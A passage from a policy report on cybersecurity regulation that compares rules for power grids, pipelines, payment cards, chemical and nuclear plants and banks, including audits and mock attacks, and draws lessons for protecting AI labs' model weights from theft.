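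Confidential reporting has two drawbacks. It removes most of the pressure from outsiders, so a firm that reports to a passive authority can end up worse supervised than if the press had seen its reports. The authority also becomes a target. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans, although CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything. An office that held records of every leading lab's weaknesses would need security at least as good as the labs'.

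### What carries over to a handful of labs

Public pressure would probably improve security less at AI labs than it has at other firms. People who learn that a shop has lost their card details are victims themselves, so they have a reason to leave. Someone who uses a lab's model can't see how the lab stores the weights, and the model works just as well after a foreign agency has copied it. Business customers might ask more questions, but they would mostly care about the safety of their own data.

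Breach notices probably help partly because people respond by freezing their credit or closing an account. People at risk from a stolen model could not protect themselves as well, because they have no similar way to block its use. A prompt report to the government would still be useful. If officials knew that criminals had a model with strong hacking abilities, they could warn hospitals and power companies, and intelligence agencies could try to find out who was running it. This is a reason to require firms to report theft even if nobody has been harmed yet, as the EU's code does and California's law does not.

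There are too few leading labs for a study like Kesari's, but their small number would also make them easier to inspect. The Office for Civil Rights had tens of thousands of complaints to handle and the Pentagon has tens of thousands of contractors, whereas one small team could visit a lab after every serious incident.

The findings on self-attestation apply most directly to AI labs, since they don't depend on customers or on large numbers. Labs have bigger and better security teams than most defence contractors, so they should make fewer mistakes out of ignorance. But they have the same motive to judge themselves generously, and the executive who signs the attestation may not know about a forgotten server. Mitch and colleagues sketch three compliance regimes for AI labs, and all three combine incident reports with audits by the government or an outside assessor.

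Until such audits exist, a government would do better to ask labs for figures, such as the number of copies of the weights, than for an opinion on whether their security is adequate. An executive who invented a figure would risk being caught if an inspector later checked it.

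## What happened when regulators prescribed the measures?

The bodies that regulate America's electricity grid, pipelines and card payments all began by requiring specific security measures, and all later gave firms more choice over which measures to take. Detailed rules gave inspectors something definite to check and set a minimum for firms that had neglected security. But the grid's rules were slow to change, and the government's hastily written pipeline rules required work that operators said was impossible. The card industry had an easier task, because every shop and bank that handles cards has to protect the same kind of data.

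### Electricity: an industry writes its own rules

A problem at one power company can cut off electricity to the customers of many others. In 1965, a failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States without power. The industry then founded NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, to write common standards. These were voluntary for decades, and some companies didn't fully follow them. NERC asked for legal powers. After the 2003 blackout, the largest in the grid's history, Congress made the standards compulsory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

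Under this law, NERC drafts the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC can also order NERC to deal with a problem. This avoids much of the expertise problem, because FERC's staff only have to judge drafts written by people who run power systems, which is easier than writing their own. But it also gives the industry a large say in how strict its own rules are.

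The cybersecurity rules are called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and FERC approved the first version in 2008. According to *Economic Impacts of Rules-based versus Risk-based Cybersecurity Regulations in Critical Infrastructure Providers*, by Massacci, Ruprai and colleagues, companies report on their compliance every year and are audited every three years. In January 2019 NERC announced that a group of utilities it didn't name would pay a $10 million penalty for 127 violations.

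### What the grid's rule on software fixes requires

NERC's *CIP-007-6*, the standard on managing the security of important grid systems, shows what a detailed rule looks like in practice. For security patches, a company has to take four steps:

1. It lists the sources it will watch for new patches, such as the makers of its software.
2. At least once every 35 days, it checks whether any new patches apply to its equipment.
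3. Within 35 days of finishing that check, it either installs each patch that applies or writes a dated plan for dealing with the flaw.
4. It carries out the plan by the date it has set, unless a designated senior manager approves a later one.

If a patch comes out the day after a check, the company may take up to 70 days to respond, and its response can be only a plan. NERC sets no final deadline, because changing a running control system can endanger the power supply. A company may, for example, put the work off until the next planned outage of at least two days.

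An inspector can check most of this by comparing dates, without knowing what the patch does. A company that takes 45 days to complete a 35-day step commits a violation of the lowest of four grades, and one that takes 70 days commits a violation of the second-highest. Missing the date in its own plan is a violation of the highest grade, which gives the company a good reason to choose a generous date. To judge whether the date is too generous, the inspector has to understand both the flaw and the equipment. The rule is prescriptive up to the plan, but the plan itself works like a small management rule.

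The rule also produces a lot of paperwork. Energy Central's *NERC CIP needs vulnerability management, not patch management* questions whether companies need to check every 35 days for patches to products that rarely get them. Another article on the site objects that a company can't set a patch aside on the grounds that it removes almost no risk, even if the time would be better spent on other flaws. NERC's guidance partly answers this by explaining that companies don't have to install every patch, and that a plan may consist of steps they have already taken, such as switching off a function that several flaws depend on. But they still have to document their decision, often for each device.

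Other parts of the same standard are much less specific. Companies must use some method to deter, detect or prevent malicious software, but NERC lets them choose which because their equipment varies so much. They must also protect unneeded sockets on their machines by disabling them, locking them or putting up a sign. A sign won't stop an intruder, but according to NERC's guidance it is meant for the employee who is about to charge an infected phone from a control-room computer. An auditor can accept a sign as easily as a lock, although the two give very different protection.

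### How the grid's rules aged

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the CIP standards didn't fully cover the good practices in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Mitch and colleagues cite this as a sign that rules written by an industry may be less strict than the government would like. GAO also warned that FERC hadn't assessed the risk of a coordinated attack on many sites in different places. Most of the standards' requirements applied to the most important systems, but an attacker could do just as much damage by disabling many small ones at once.

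FERC opened an inquiry into possible improvements in 2020 and withdrew it in June 2025, according to NERC's *FERC Orders/Rules 2025*. But in March 2026, almost seven years after GAO's warning, FERC approved stronger protection for less important systems, including checks on the identity of remote users. FERC (2026) cited the risk of a coordinated attack as a reason.

The CIP standards also fell behind changes in technology. They were designed around physical machines with a fixed set of software, but many organisations now run virtual machines, which can share hardware and move between servers. Virtual machines can improve security because an operator can keep programs apart and rebuild a damaged system quickly. Utilities could not make full use of them under the existing rules.

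FERC asked for views on this in 2020, NERC submitted new standards in July 2024, and FERC approved them in March 2026. Utilities can adopt them voluntarily from late 2026 and must comply from April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The new versions focus more on security objectives and less on specific controls. They also add work, because companies will have to identify and track their virtual machines as well as their physical ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026).

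Some outdated requirements get less attention. CIP-007-6, which FERC approved in 2016, requires companies to have users change their passwords at least every 15 months on systems where a password is the only login check. NIST's guidelines now forbid requiring periodic password changes.

Some grid equipment could not meet the rules. Control systems last 15 to 20 years, and a satellite clock or a door controller may lack a function that a standard requires. FERC therefore had NERC create a procedure for exceptions. A company had to explain why it couldn't comply, propose another measure that gave comparable security, and say how it would eventually do without the exception. NERC or one of its regional bodies then had to approve the exception. Utilities complained that they had to apply again just to add another door controller of the same type.

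NERC proposed to let companies decide for themselves when a system was incapable of complying, and to rely on audits to catch abuse. FERC objected in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) that nobody would know how many exceptions companies were taking, beyond those an auditor happened to find. It agreed to drop the approval step but ordered NERC to write clear criteria, require a report on each exception, and send FERC a summary every year. A regulator with few experts could use the same compromise for AI labs. Labs with a good reason to do things differently wouldn't have to wait for approval, and the experts could concentrate on the unusual cases.

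### When more rules buy less security

Massacci and colleagues built a mathematical model of how grid operators respond to two kinds of regulation. In a pure "rules-based" system, the government prescribes controls, audits operators and fines those that fail, but doesn't penalise them for successful attacks. In a pure "risk-based" system, it prescribes nothing and carries out no audits, but penalises an operator after a successful attack. The United States is close to the first system, and Britain was close to the second when they wrote the paper. National Grid, which operates in both countries, helped them calibrate the model.

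An operator divides its security spending between R, the cost of complying with the rules, and K, the cost of dealing with risks it has identified itself. In slightly simplified notation, its payoff is

S − R − K − a(R) − F × p(A, R, K)

Here S is the money the regulator lets the operator collect, for instance through electricity prices, and a(R) is the expected penalty for failing audits, which falls as the operator spends more on compliance. F is the total of fines and losses from a successful attack, and p is the probability of such an attack, which rises with the attacker's effort A and falls with both kinds of spending. The attacker's payoff is the reward times p, minus A. The regulator wants to limit the damage to society and what it pays the operator, and it values proof that the operator complies.

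The regulator sets penalties knowing that the operator and the attacker will each choose their best response to the other. As penalties change, the operator's behaviour switches abruptly between distinct patterns. If all penalties are low, the operator does nothing. If penalties for failed audits dominate, it spends only on compliance and stops assessing its own risks. If penalties for successful attacks are larger, it looks for its worst weaknesses and fixes them. Very strong incentives to comply would eventually make an attack not worth the effort, but an operator may not be able to afford that much compliance.

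For example, an operator might have $10 million a year for security. It has concluded that its old control systems need $6 million of work, and the measures its regulator prescribes cost $4 million, so it can pay for both. If the regulator then adds requirements that cost another $4 million, only $2 million remains for the control systems. The added requirements make the operator safer only if they improve security more than the control-system work they displace.

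By contrast, no regulator caps the leading labs' prices, and they could pay for both kinds of work. But their security engineers have limited time, so a long list of requirements could still crowd out better projects.

The risk-based system also relies on the government finding out that an attack has succeeded. This is a bigger weakness for labs than for the grid, because a theft of weights may stay hidden, while a blackout is hard to miss. Audits can find weak defences even when nobody knows of a theft.

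The model helps explain how such incentives might work, but regulators can't use it to decide where to set them, because Massacci and colleagues had no way to measure attackers' rewards or effort. They tested their ideas mainly with security leaders in the energy industry, many of whom favoured detailed rules for firms with immature security and more freedom for firms with an established way of managing risk. This seems sensible for the American grid, where nearly 400 firms range from multinationals to tiny rural operators. The leading AI labs would probably all claim to belong in the mature group, but a firm with a large security team can still get the basics wrong, as Anthropic did in March 2026 when a misconfigured system exposed its plans.

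### Pipelines: rules written in a hurry

In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline suffered a ransomware attack and took its 5,500-mile network offline for nearly a week. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, is also responsible for pipeline security. After the attack, it issued directives that imposed cybersecurity requirements on pipeline operators for the first time. The most detailed one came in July.

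The directive that gave operators 15 or 30 days to install patches also required them to reset every password in their office systems by 25 August and every password on their industrial equipment by 23 November. They had to scan for malicious software every week and use allowlisting, which lets a computer run only programs that its owner has approved. They also had to adopt "zero trust", a design in which users and devices don't get access just because they are already inside the network.

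Operators said that they could not comply and that the TSA had not considered how their systems worked. A company can update an office laptop overnight, but a patch on a computer that controls pumps may interrupt the flow of fuel. In July 2022, after negotiations with the industry, the TSA replaced the directive. Dempsey compares the two versions.

| Subject | Directive of July 2021 | Directive of July 2022 |
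|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All | Those whose compromise could disrupt operations |
| Passwords | Reset all by fixed dates | Follow the operator's own schedule, with other protection for critical systems left out of it |
| Patches | Install within 15 or 30 days | Follow the operator's own timetable, with priority for flaws that attackers already exploit |
| Malicious software | Scan every week | Monitor continuously |
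| Unapproved programs | Use allowlisting | Stop unauthorised code from running |
| Known malicious internet addresses | Use filters | Have some means of blocking them |

The TSA's main mistakes in 2021 were treating all systems alike and setting deadlines without knowing what the work involved. Healey considers pipeline companies fairly similar to one another and slow to change, which should make detailed rules easier to write for them than for most industries. So the trouble probably came more from haste and inexperience than from prescribing measures.

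The TSA kept most of its original aims. Operators still had to control who could log in, fix dangerous flaws and watch for intruders. Dempsey thinks the requirements for keeping and analysing logs became stronger. In several places the TSA replaced the name of a tool with the result the tool was meant to achieve.

But some of the measures that the TSA dropped were useful. One was allowlisting, which CISA recommended to operators of critical infrastructure and which at least one AI lab, Anthropic, uses. Dempsey also found gaps in the new version, which had 36 controls by his count but did not mention staff training or the security of suppliers. He warns the government against treating whatever an industry will accept as a complete set of controls. An agency without expertise can demand unworkable measures and also give up useful ones. The TSA did not recognise which of its demands were unworkable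 in 2021, and it may not have been able to tell which of the industry's objections were exaggerated in 2022.

The TSA meant the directives as a stopgap. An agency can issue an emergency directive in weeks, but a permanent rule takes years. The TSA proposed one in November 2024, more than three years after the attack. It would largely continue the 2022 approach by making operators run their own security programmes.

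### Payment cards: the same data everywhere

Card payments, like the grid, have a weak-link problem. If thieves steal card numbers from one careless shop, they can use them at many others, and the banks bear much of the loss. The big card companies therefore agreed on a common rulebook, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). They enforce it through contracts, so a shop that wants to accept cards must comply even where no law requires it.

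The standard has twelve main requirements, each with detailed instructions and tests. For example, a shop must map where card data goes, restrict access to the systems that hold it, and install patches for critical flaws within a month. Once the bank has approved a payment, the shop must not keep the card's security code, the short number that customers type in when they buy online.

The ban on keeping the code shows why detailed rules suit this industry. Every shop receives the code for the same purpose and none needs it afterwards, so the standard's writers had to settle the question only once. The ban also works against attackers of any skill, because they can't steal a code from a shop that no longer has it. An assessor can check compliance by searching the shop's records.

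Most of the requirements are harder to apply everywhere, so the standard gives firms two ways to depart from them. One is to use an equivalent measure, which the standard calls a "compensating control", when a genuine technical or business constraint prevents the firm from complying. For example, a shop with an old till that can no longer receive patches might put it on a separate network, let it contact only the bank's payment system, and monitor the connection. The shop has to document why it can't comply, which risk remains, and how the substitute deals with that risk. The substitute can't be something that the standard already requires of the shop for the same purpose.

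Since 2022 firms have also been able to use a "customized approach" without having to show why they can't meet a requirement as written. The standard gives an objective for most requirements, and a firm can design its own control to meet it. The firm has to analyse the risks, test the control and document the evidence. An assessor then has to work out how to test a control that the standard doesn't describe. The approach is intended for firms with strong security teams. A few requirements are excluded, including the ban on keeping security codes.

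Stating the objective next to each control protects against mistakes by the people who wrote the rules. For instance, a government could cap the rate at which data can leave the servers that hold a lab's weights, and state that the objective is to prevent anyone from copying the weights before the lab notices. If the cap turned out to be useless or harmful at one lab, that lab could propose something better without waiting for a new law. But someone would have to judge the proposal. In the card industry, assessors do this, and the firms they assess usually hire them. Some of the companies that scan shops' systems have also failed to detect known flaws.

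### Where detailed rules worked best

Nobody knows how many thefts or blackouts these rules prevented, but the rules reached firms that voluntary standards had not. A minimum standard is most useful where one firm's poor security endangers the others, as in the power grid and card payments. AI labs share this problem to some extent. A state that wants a leading model can choose the lab that is easiest to steal from, so excellent security at one lab does little good if a competitor with an equally capable model is careless.

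A minimum standard can also lead firms to do no more than it requires. One expert told Mitch and colleagues that firms under rigid rules may treat compliance as a box-ticking exercise and assume that completing it has made them secure. But a firm that only ticks boxes may still be safer than one that does nothing, provided the required measures are useful.

Prescription has a good record against dangers that don't adapt. American safety rules require pipeline operators to protect steel pipes from corrosion, usually with a weak electric current. The method is well established and works for pipes in a wide range of conditions. Damage by ploughs and diggers depends on who works near a pipe, so the same regulator requires each operator to write its own prevention plan. Dempsey takes this as a model for cybersecurity, where a regulator could choose a different kind of rule for each part of the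 problem. Unlike corrosion, though, attackers look for ways around the prescribed measures.

It also helps if the government has done the job itself. American firms that handle classified information must follow detailed procedures under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that these rules were easier to understand and follow because they were unambiguous, though other interviewees found prescriptive standards too rigid. The government has protected its own secrets for generations, so it can require contractors to follow practices it already uses. It can also stop giving work to firms that don't comply, and people who deliberately mishandle secrets can go to prison. The government has no comparable experience of training AI models, but it has vetted staff and guarded buildings, which labs would also need to do to keep out a foreign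 intelligence service.

Security rules for power grids, pipelines and payment cards have all moved from prescribing measures towards setting objectives. American health officials, after two decades of flexible rules, proposed to require particular controls such as multi-factor login. Both groups of regulators seem to be heading towards firm requirements for some basic measures and more freedom elsewhere.

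### How alike are the labs?

Labs are alike in some of the places where attackers are most likely to start. Their employees use laptops, email and online accounts much as other companies' employees do, and a stolen password is dangerous at any lab. All labs also store weights as files, which they can count, encrypt and delete. A forgotten copy of the weights is a little like a security code that a shop has kept needlessly, since the lab gains nothing from it and a thief could use it.

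The labs' systems for training and running models have less in common. Google trains its models on chips it designed, in its own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity from other companies. A rule about the hardware that limits outgoing data would therefore apply to different equipment at each lab, some of it owned by a supplier. The labs don't follow a single set of written rules either. Mitch and colleagues found that the published frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on a variety of security standards.

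Test environments change especially fast. OpenAI changed its test environments after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, partly by using virtual machines. If a law passed in June 2026 had prescribed the company's earlier set-up, it would have needed rewriting within months. Electric grid regulators took more than six years to revise their rules to accommodate virtual machines.

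## What happened when regulators set goals, approved plans or tested defences?

Regulators of American chemical and nuclear plants, British utilities and European banks have mostly let firms choose their own security controls. Goals don't go out of date as quickly as the grid's detailed instructions did. But someone still has to judge whether each firm's choices are good enough, and these regulators often had few people who could. They learned most about a firm's defences when they described a particular attacker and had someone act as that attacker in a test.

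### Chemical plants: 18 goals and a plan for each site

An attacker could release toxic gas from a chemical plant into the nearest town, or steal chemicals to make a weapon. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up a programme called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) to protect the most dangerous sites, and its agency CISA later ran it. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) describes how the programme worked:

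1. A site that acquired enough of any of more than 300 listed chemicals had 60 days to report them in an online survey.
2. Officials decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, put it in one of four tiers.
3. A high-risk site had 120 days to assess its own weaknesses and submit a security plan.
4. Analysts reviewed the plan, inspectors visited the site, and the department approved the plan or asked for changes.
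5. Inspectors returned, usually after 12 to 18 months, to check that the site was following its plan.

In 2023, about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical sites counted as high-risk. Because the department sorted the sites first, it did not have to review plans for the other 93%.

Each plan had to meet 18 standards, on subjects such as fences, background checks and cybersecurity. The department called them performance standards, and the law barred it from rejecting a plan just because it lacked a particular measure. The cybersecurity standard required sites to "deter cyber sabotage", particularly by preventing unauthorised access to the computers that control chemical processes. It gave no way to measure success, so it wasn't performance-based by Dempsey's definition.

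In practice, inspectors used lists of security measures. Their handbook sorted sites by how much they relied on networked computers to control or guard the chemicals. Inspectors expected a site that relied on them very little to have access controls, password management and staff training, among other measures. A site that relied on them heavily also needed regular audits, network monitoring and a disaster recovery plan. A company could propose its own approach, but inspectors already had a fairly definite idea of what to look for.

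In 2019 the programme had 136 inspectors but only two cyber analysts, who were supposed to review the cybersecurity part of the plans. The department estimated that about 130 sites, or 4%, relied so heavily on computers that inspecting them required an analyst's knowledge. GAO also found that the programme didn't systematically track what its inspectors knew about cybersecurity.

The inspectors read documents, interviewed staff and toured server rooms, but they never tried to break into a site's systems, because a test could disrupt the plant. They could ask staff to demonstrate that a control worked, but if staff said this would violate company policy, the inspectors had to rely on more documents instead. The department could therefore establish that a site was following its plan without learning whether the plan would stop an attacker.

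The department had published guidance in May 2009 with examples of measures to help sites meet the standards. By 2020 it had not reviewed or updated the guidance and had no process for doing so, although the guidance recommended periodic updates. Three of the five industry associations that GAO interviewed still found it a helpful baseline, while two said their larger members had outgrown it. GAO gave annual cybersecurity training and changing passwords as an example of what a site might promise in its plan, but the evidence for both is weak.

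The chemical programme went more than ten years without revising its guidance, even though it didn't need the formal approvals that slowed the electricity regulators. A flexible legal structure helps only if the agency has staff whose job is to keep the guidance up to date.

### The end of CFATS

Congress never made CFATS permanent. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios (2023) reported. Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" if the programme lapsed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Its legal authority expired on 28 July, and CISA could no longer inspect sites or make them follow their plans.

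Four months after the lapse, CISA's head of chemical security wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) that the agency had been inspecting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them. CISA had also been about to propose stronger physical and cybersecurity standards, so the lapse stopped the update that GAO had found overdue.

These figures show that inspectors still found things to fix after 15 years of regulation, but not how many attacks the fixes would have prevented. Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* cites a DHS figure that sites increased their security measures by almost 60% under CFATS, which doesn't measure prevented attacks either.

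Comparing the same sites with and without regulation after the lapse could have helped answer the question. But GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, found that CISA had not assessed the effects of ending the programme. When GAO asked to see the old inspection data, CISA no longer kept them in a form that was easy to review. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year, so Congress could now revive the law much faster than the agency could rebuild its expertise.

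After CFATS lapsed, CISA and the companies both missed its terrorist watchlist checks most. The government had checked about 500,000 people with access to dangerous chemicals, at a cost of roughly $500,000 a year. Companies can't do this themselves because they have no access to the list. Murray claimed that CISA would "likely" have caught a suspected terrorist in the first four months after the lapse, when about 36,000 people went unchecked. "Likely" seems a little strong. The programme had found just over ten possible matches in its lifetime, or about one in 50,000 people, so the chance of at least one match among 36,000 was roughly even.

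### Nuclear power: the government names the attacker

An American nuclear plant must be able to defeat a hypothetical attacker that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has defined and calls the "design basis threat". The public description includes well-trained armed assailants, who may work in several teams, have help from an insider, and use vehicle bombs or cyber attacks. The NRC keeps their number and exact weapons secret.

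The NRC can demand a lot from a plant without choosing its controls, because it specifies the attackers the plant must stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need four minutes to get from the outer fence to the cooling pumps, and guards need five minutes to respond to an alarm at the fence. The plant would fail. It could station guards closer to the pumps, install a door that takes two minutes to break through, or move the alarm further out. Any of these could work, and the plant's managers know best which is cheapest. The official has to know what the attackers can do and be able to check the plant's timings, but doesn't have to design the defences.

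When a regulator names the kind of attacker a company must defend against, the two can argue about facts, such as how long a door would hold, rather than about how much security is "adequate". This also divides the work sensibly, because governments usually know more about attackers and companies know more about their own sites. The EU's code for AI labs also requires a named kind of attacker, but the lab makes the first decision about whether it must plan for intelligence agencies.

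Naming the attacker also limits what the plant has to do. Under a separate NRC regulation, plants don't have to protect themselves against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because that is the state's job. A security rule for AI labs couldn't simply copy this exemption, since foreign intelligence services are the attackers that labs are least able to stop. The government would have to decide how much of that defence to require of a lab and how much to provide itself.

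### The nuclear cyber plan

The federal rule on nuclear cybersecurity, 10 CFR 73.54, assumes the same attacker. According to eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, a plant must provide "high assurance" that its computers are adequately protected against cyber attacks up to and including the design basis threat. The rule covers systems used for safety, security and emergency response, and any supporting equipment that could affect them.

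US nuclear plants had until November 2009 to submit a cyber security plan to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for approval. A plant has to identify the systems that need protection, defend them in layers, and explain how it would detect an attack, limit the damage and recover. It keeps its detailed procedures on site, where inspectors can read them. The NRC also publishes a guide, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, which describes one approach that its staff consider acceptable.

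A newer rule requires less certainty from plants licensed under a more flexible set of regulations. According to eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, these plants need to give only "reasonable assurance", with a programme proportionate to the harm a cyber attack could do.

Specifying which attacker to defend against helps less with computer security than with physical security. An engineer can measure how long a steel door resists a cutting torch, but nobody can say how many weeks a skilled hacker would need to find an unknown flaw in a control system. Inspectors therefore have to rely more on judgement when they review cybersecurity plans.

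Cybersecurity also accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings that inspectors recorded at nuclear power plants in 2025, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Nearly all the findings, in every area, were of very low significance, but they suggest that inspectors can still find many problems after a plan is approved. The NRC expects fewer cyber findings as the plants' programmes mature, but its current series of cyber inspections began only in 2022, 13 years after the rule.

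### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC stages "force-on-force" exercises to test whether a plant can stop the attacker it is required to defend against. Congress requires these exercises at least once every three years. In the 2025 programme, inspectors first studied the plant's defences and rehearsed attacks on a model of the site. They then designed scenarios to target possible weaknesses, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command.

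A mock attack force carried out each scenario with simulated weapons and explosives. It tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One group of guards fought the mock force while another continued to protect the plant against real attackers.

The NRC rated an exercise effective if the guards carried out the approved defence successfully, marginal if the attackers destroyed some but not all of the equipment on their list, and ineffective if the defence failed. If something went wrong with the exercise itself, the result was indeterminate.

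In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises, one or two of them at a plant that makes nuclear fuel. It rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. For 2023 it reported that 33 of 35 were effective, one was indeterminate and one was ineffective. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

These numbers are more informative than anything CISA could show for chemical plants, because they come from actual attempts to get past the defences. They overstate security in some ways, since the tested plants know roughly when an exercise will take place and real attackers might use tactics that nobody can safely simulate. But the scenarios deliberately targeted weak points, so they may have been harder than an average attack.

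A plant that loses an exercise faces few formal consequences. Every loss since 2018 led to a finding of "very low security significance", the lowest rating on the NRC's scale, even though the mock attackers might have caused a release of radiation. The plant had to correct the weakness and, where necessary, add temporary protection in the meantime. The exercises have therefore served more to find flaws than to decide whether plants may keep operating.

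### Who should run the test?

In April 2026 the NRC decided to stop running the exercises itself after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028. Plants will then run their own exercises and the NRC will watch, according to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The decision was part of an overhaul in response to a 2024 law and an order from President Trump to streamline the agency. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the new security inspections will take about half the resources.

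The commissioners also rejected their staff's advice on how many exercises to run until then. The staff had wanted two at each inspection, because a single exercise can end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack (King 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*). The commissioners kept the number at one, plus the inspection of an exercise run by the plant.

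King also describes a new scoring system that will limit how many of the named attacker's capabilities a single scenario can use. The industry is developing the system, so the plants would help decide how hard their own test can be, though NRC staff will evaluate the system before adopting it.

Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared the future exercises to a professional wrestling match. In *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026), he argues that exercises run entirely by a plant's own people create a conflict of interest, which the NRC is legally required to mitigate. Gardner (2026) reports in *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants* that the NRC replied that the conflict matters much less once the exercises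 are for training and are no longer graded pass or fail.

The reply is partly right, since plant managers who want to learn may well design useful exercises. They know what worries them, and they may be more candid if nobody is grading them. But the public also relied on the exercises as evidence that the plants were safe, and a company that chooses the attack, the attackers and the date can't provide that evidence. An AI lab that attacks its own test environments, as OpenAI does, can likewise find real flaws, but outsiders have little reason to be reassured when it finds none.

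The same overhaul moved cyber inspections from every two years to every three. NRC staff argued that many findings are normal when a requirement is fairly new, and that plants now comply better. The NRC has relied on outside contractors for some of its cyber expertise, and the commissioners asked for a study of whether its own staff could replace them by 2029.

### British essential services: goals that turned into a checklist

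Since 2018, British companies that provide essential services such as water, energy and transport have had a legal duty to manage the risks to their computer systems. The government's National Cyber Security Centre wrote the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) to help regulators and the companies themselves judge how well the companies manage those risks. The CAF describes outcomes, such as a company closely managing its system administrators' accounts. Each outcome has a table of indicators, for example whether administrators use separate accounts for administrative work. An assessor uses the table to decide whether the company has achieved the outcome, but the company can achieve it in ways the table doesn't list.

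Michalec, Milyaeva and Rashid (2022), in *Regulating digitisation of critical infrastructures*, interviewed 30 cybersecurity practitioners in 2020 and 2021 about how this worked. The CAF was meant to discourage box-ticking, but in some cases people used it as an exact list of what a company had to do to comply. They justified this by pointing out that many companies poorly understood their own industrial equipment and the risks to it.

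A water company may know more about its pumps than its regulator does and still have little idea how somebody could attack them. The usual argument for flexible rules is that firms know their systems better than officials do, but that knowledge may not be enough. A company that doesn't understand the threat wants to be told what to do, and it will read instructions into even a document designed not to give any.

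Michalec and colleagues conclude that outcome-based rules are more likely to succeed once firms have identified and made baseline improvements. The interviews can't show how common the checklist approach was, or whether companies that used it were less secure. But their conclusion fits what happened in health care, where two decades of flexible rules left many organisations without a proper risk analysis.

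The study also recommends that regulators clarify whether the CAF is a compliance test or a tool for a company's own risk assessment. The CAF can't easily be both. An engineer looking for weaknesses should mark the company down whenever she is unsure, but her managers have a reason to want a better mark if the regulator will read the result.

### Banks: hired attackers on live systems

Financial regulators have gone furthest in testing computer defences. In 2014 the Bank of England introduced CBEST, a scheme in which specialists attack a bank's live systems with its permission. The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a similar framework for national authorities to adopt, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for the financial firms that authorities select, normally at least once every three years.

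The tests are "intelligence-led", which means that the testers imitate attackers who might plausibly go after that particular bank. The work is divided among several groups:

- **Design:** Threat intelligence specialists, usually from an outside company, study who might attack the bank, how those groups operate and what they could learn about the bank from outside. The test scenarios come from this research.
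- **Attack:** A red team carries out the scenarios. Under DORA's detailed rules, this phase lasts at least 12 weeks.
- **Control:** A few people inside the bank manage the test and can stop it if it threatens real services. The bank's defenders don't know that it is a test.
- **Supervision:** The regulator's staff approve what the test will cover and follow its progress. Afterwards they receive a summary of the findings and the bank's plan for repairs.

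The regulator can supervise these tests without knowing how to break into a bank, but it needs people who can tell whether the scenarios are realistic, the testers are competent and the repairs deal with the problem. That takes expertise, but a few specialists can supervise many tests, and the banks pay for the testers.

If the red team gets stuck, the control group can help it continue, for instance by giving it access to an ordinary employee's computer. Without this help, the test would end there and the bank would learn nothing about the rest of its defences. A bank might stop every phishing email and still have no way of noticing an intruder who got in another way.

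This makes it hard to say who won. The schemes are designed for learning and have no simple pass mark. After the attack, the red team and the defenders review it together to see what the defenders missed. Under DORA, the authority then issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly, which a customer could easily mistake for a certificate that the bank is secure.

DORA also deals with the conflict of interest that Lyman sees in the nuclear exercises. A firm may use its own staff as attackers under certain conditions, but it must use outsiders for every third test. The largest banks must always use outsiders. When a firm uses its own staff, the threat intelligence must still come from outside the firm.

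The Bank of England publishes anonymised summaries of CBEST test findings. Many of the weaknesses are ordinary: weak or badly stored passwords, accounts with more access than they need, systems without the latest patches, poor monitoring, and staff or help desks that the testers could trick. The tested firms have large security budgets and long experience of regulation. If they make these mistakes, AI labs probably do too, and Anthropic's lapses in early 2026 were similar.

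The summaries describe types of weakness but give little information about how often the attackers reached their targets, so they can't show whether banks are becoming harder to break into. They do show that live tests are practical, since banks have allowed attacks on systems that move money. Chemical inspectors kept away from a plant's computers because a mistake could cause an accident. A lab's systems seem closer to a bank's, because a test that went wrong might interrupt a training run or a service to customers, which would be expensive but wouldn't cause a chemical accident.

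### What a passed test proves

Failed attacks can be treated like the years without a theft in the earlier example. If a red team makes n independent attempts to copy a lab's weights and all of them fail, the highest chance of success p that remains plausible comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the team's chance of success.

| Failed attempts, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the chance of success |
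|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |

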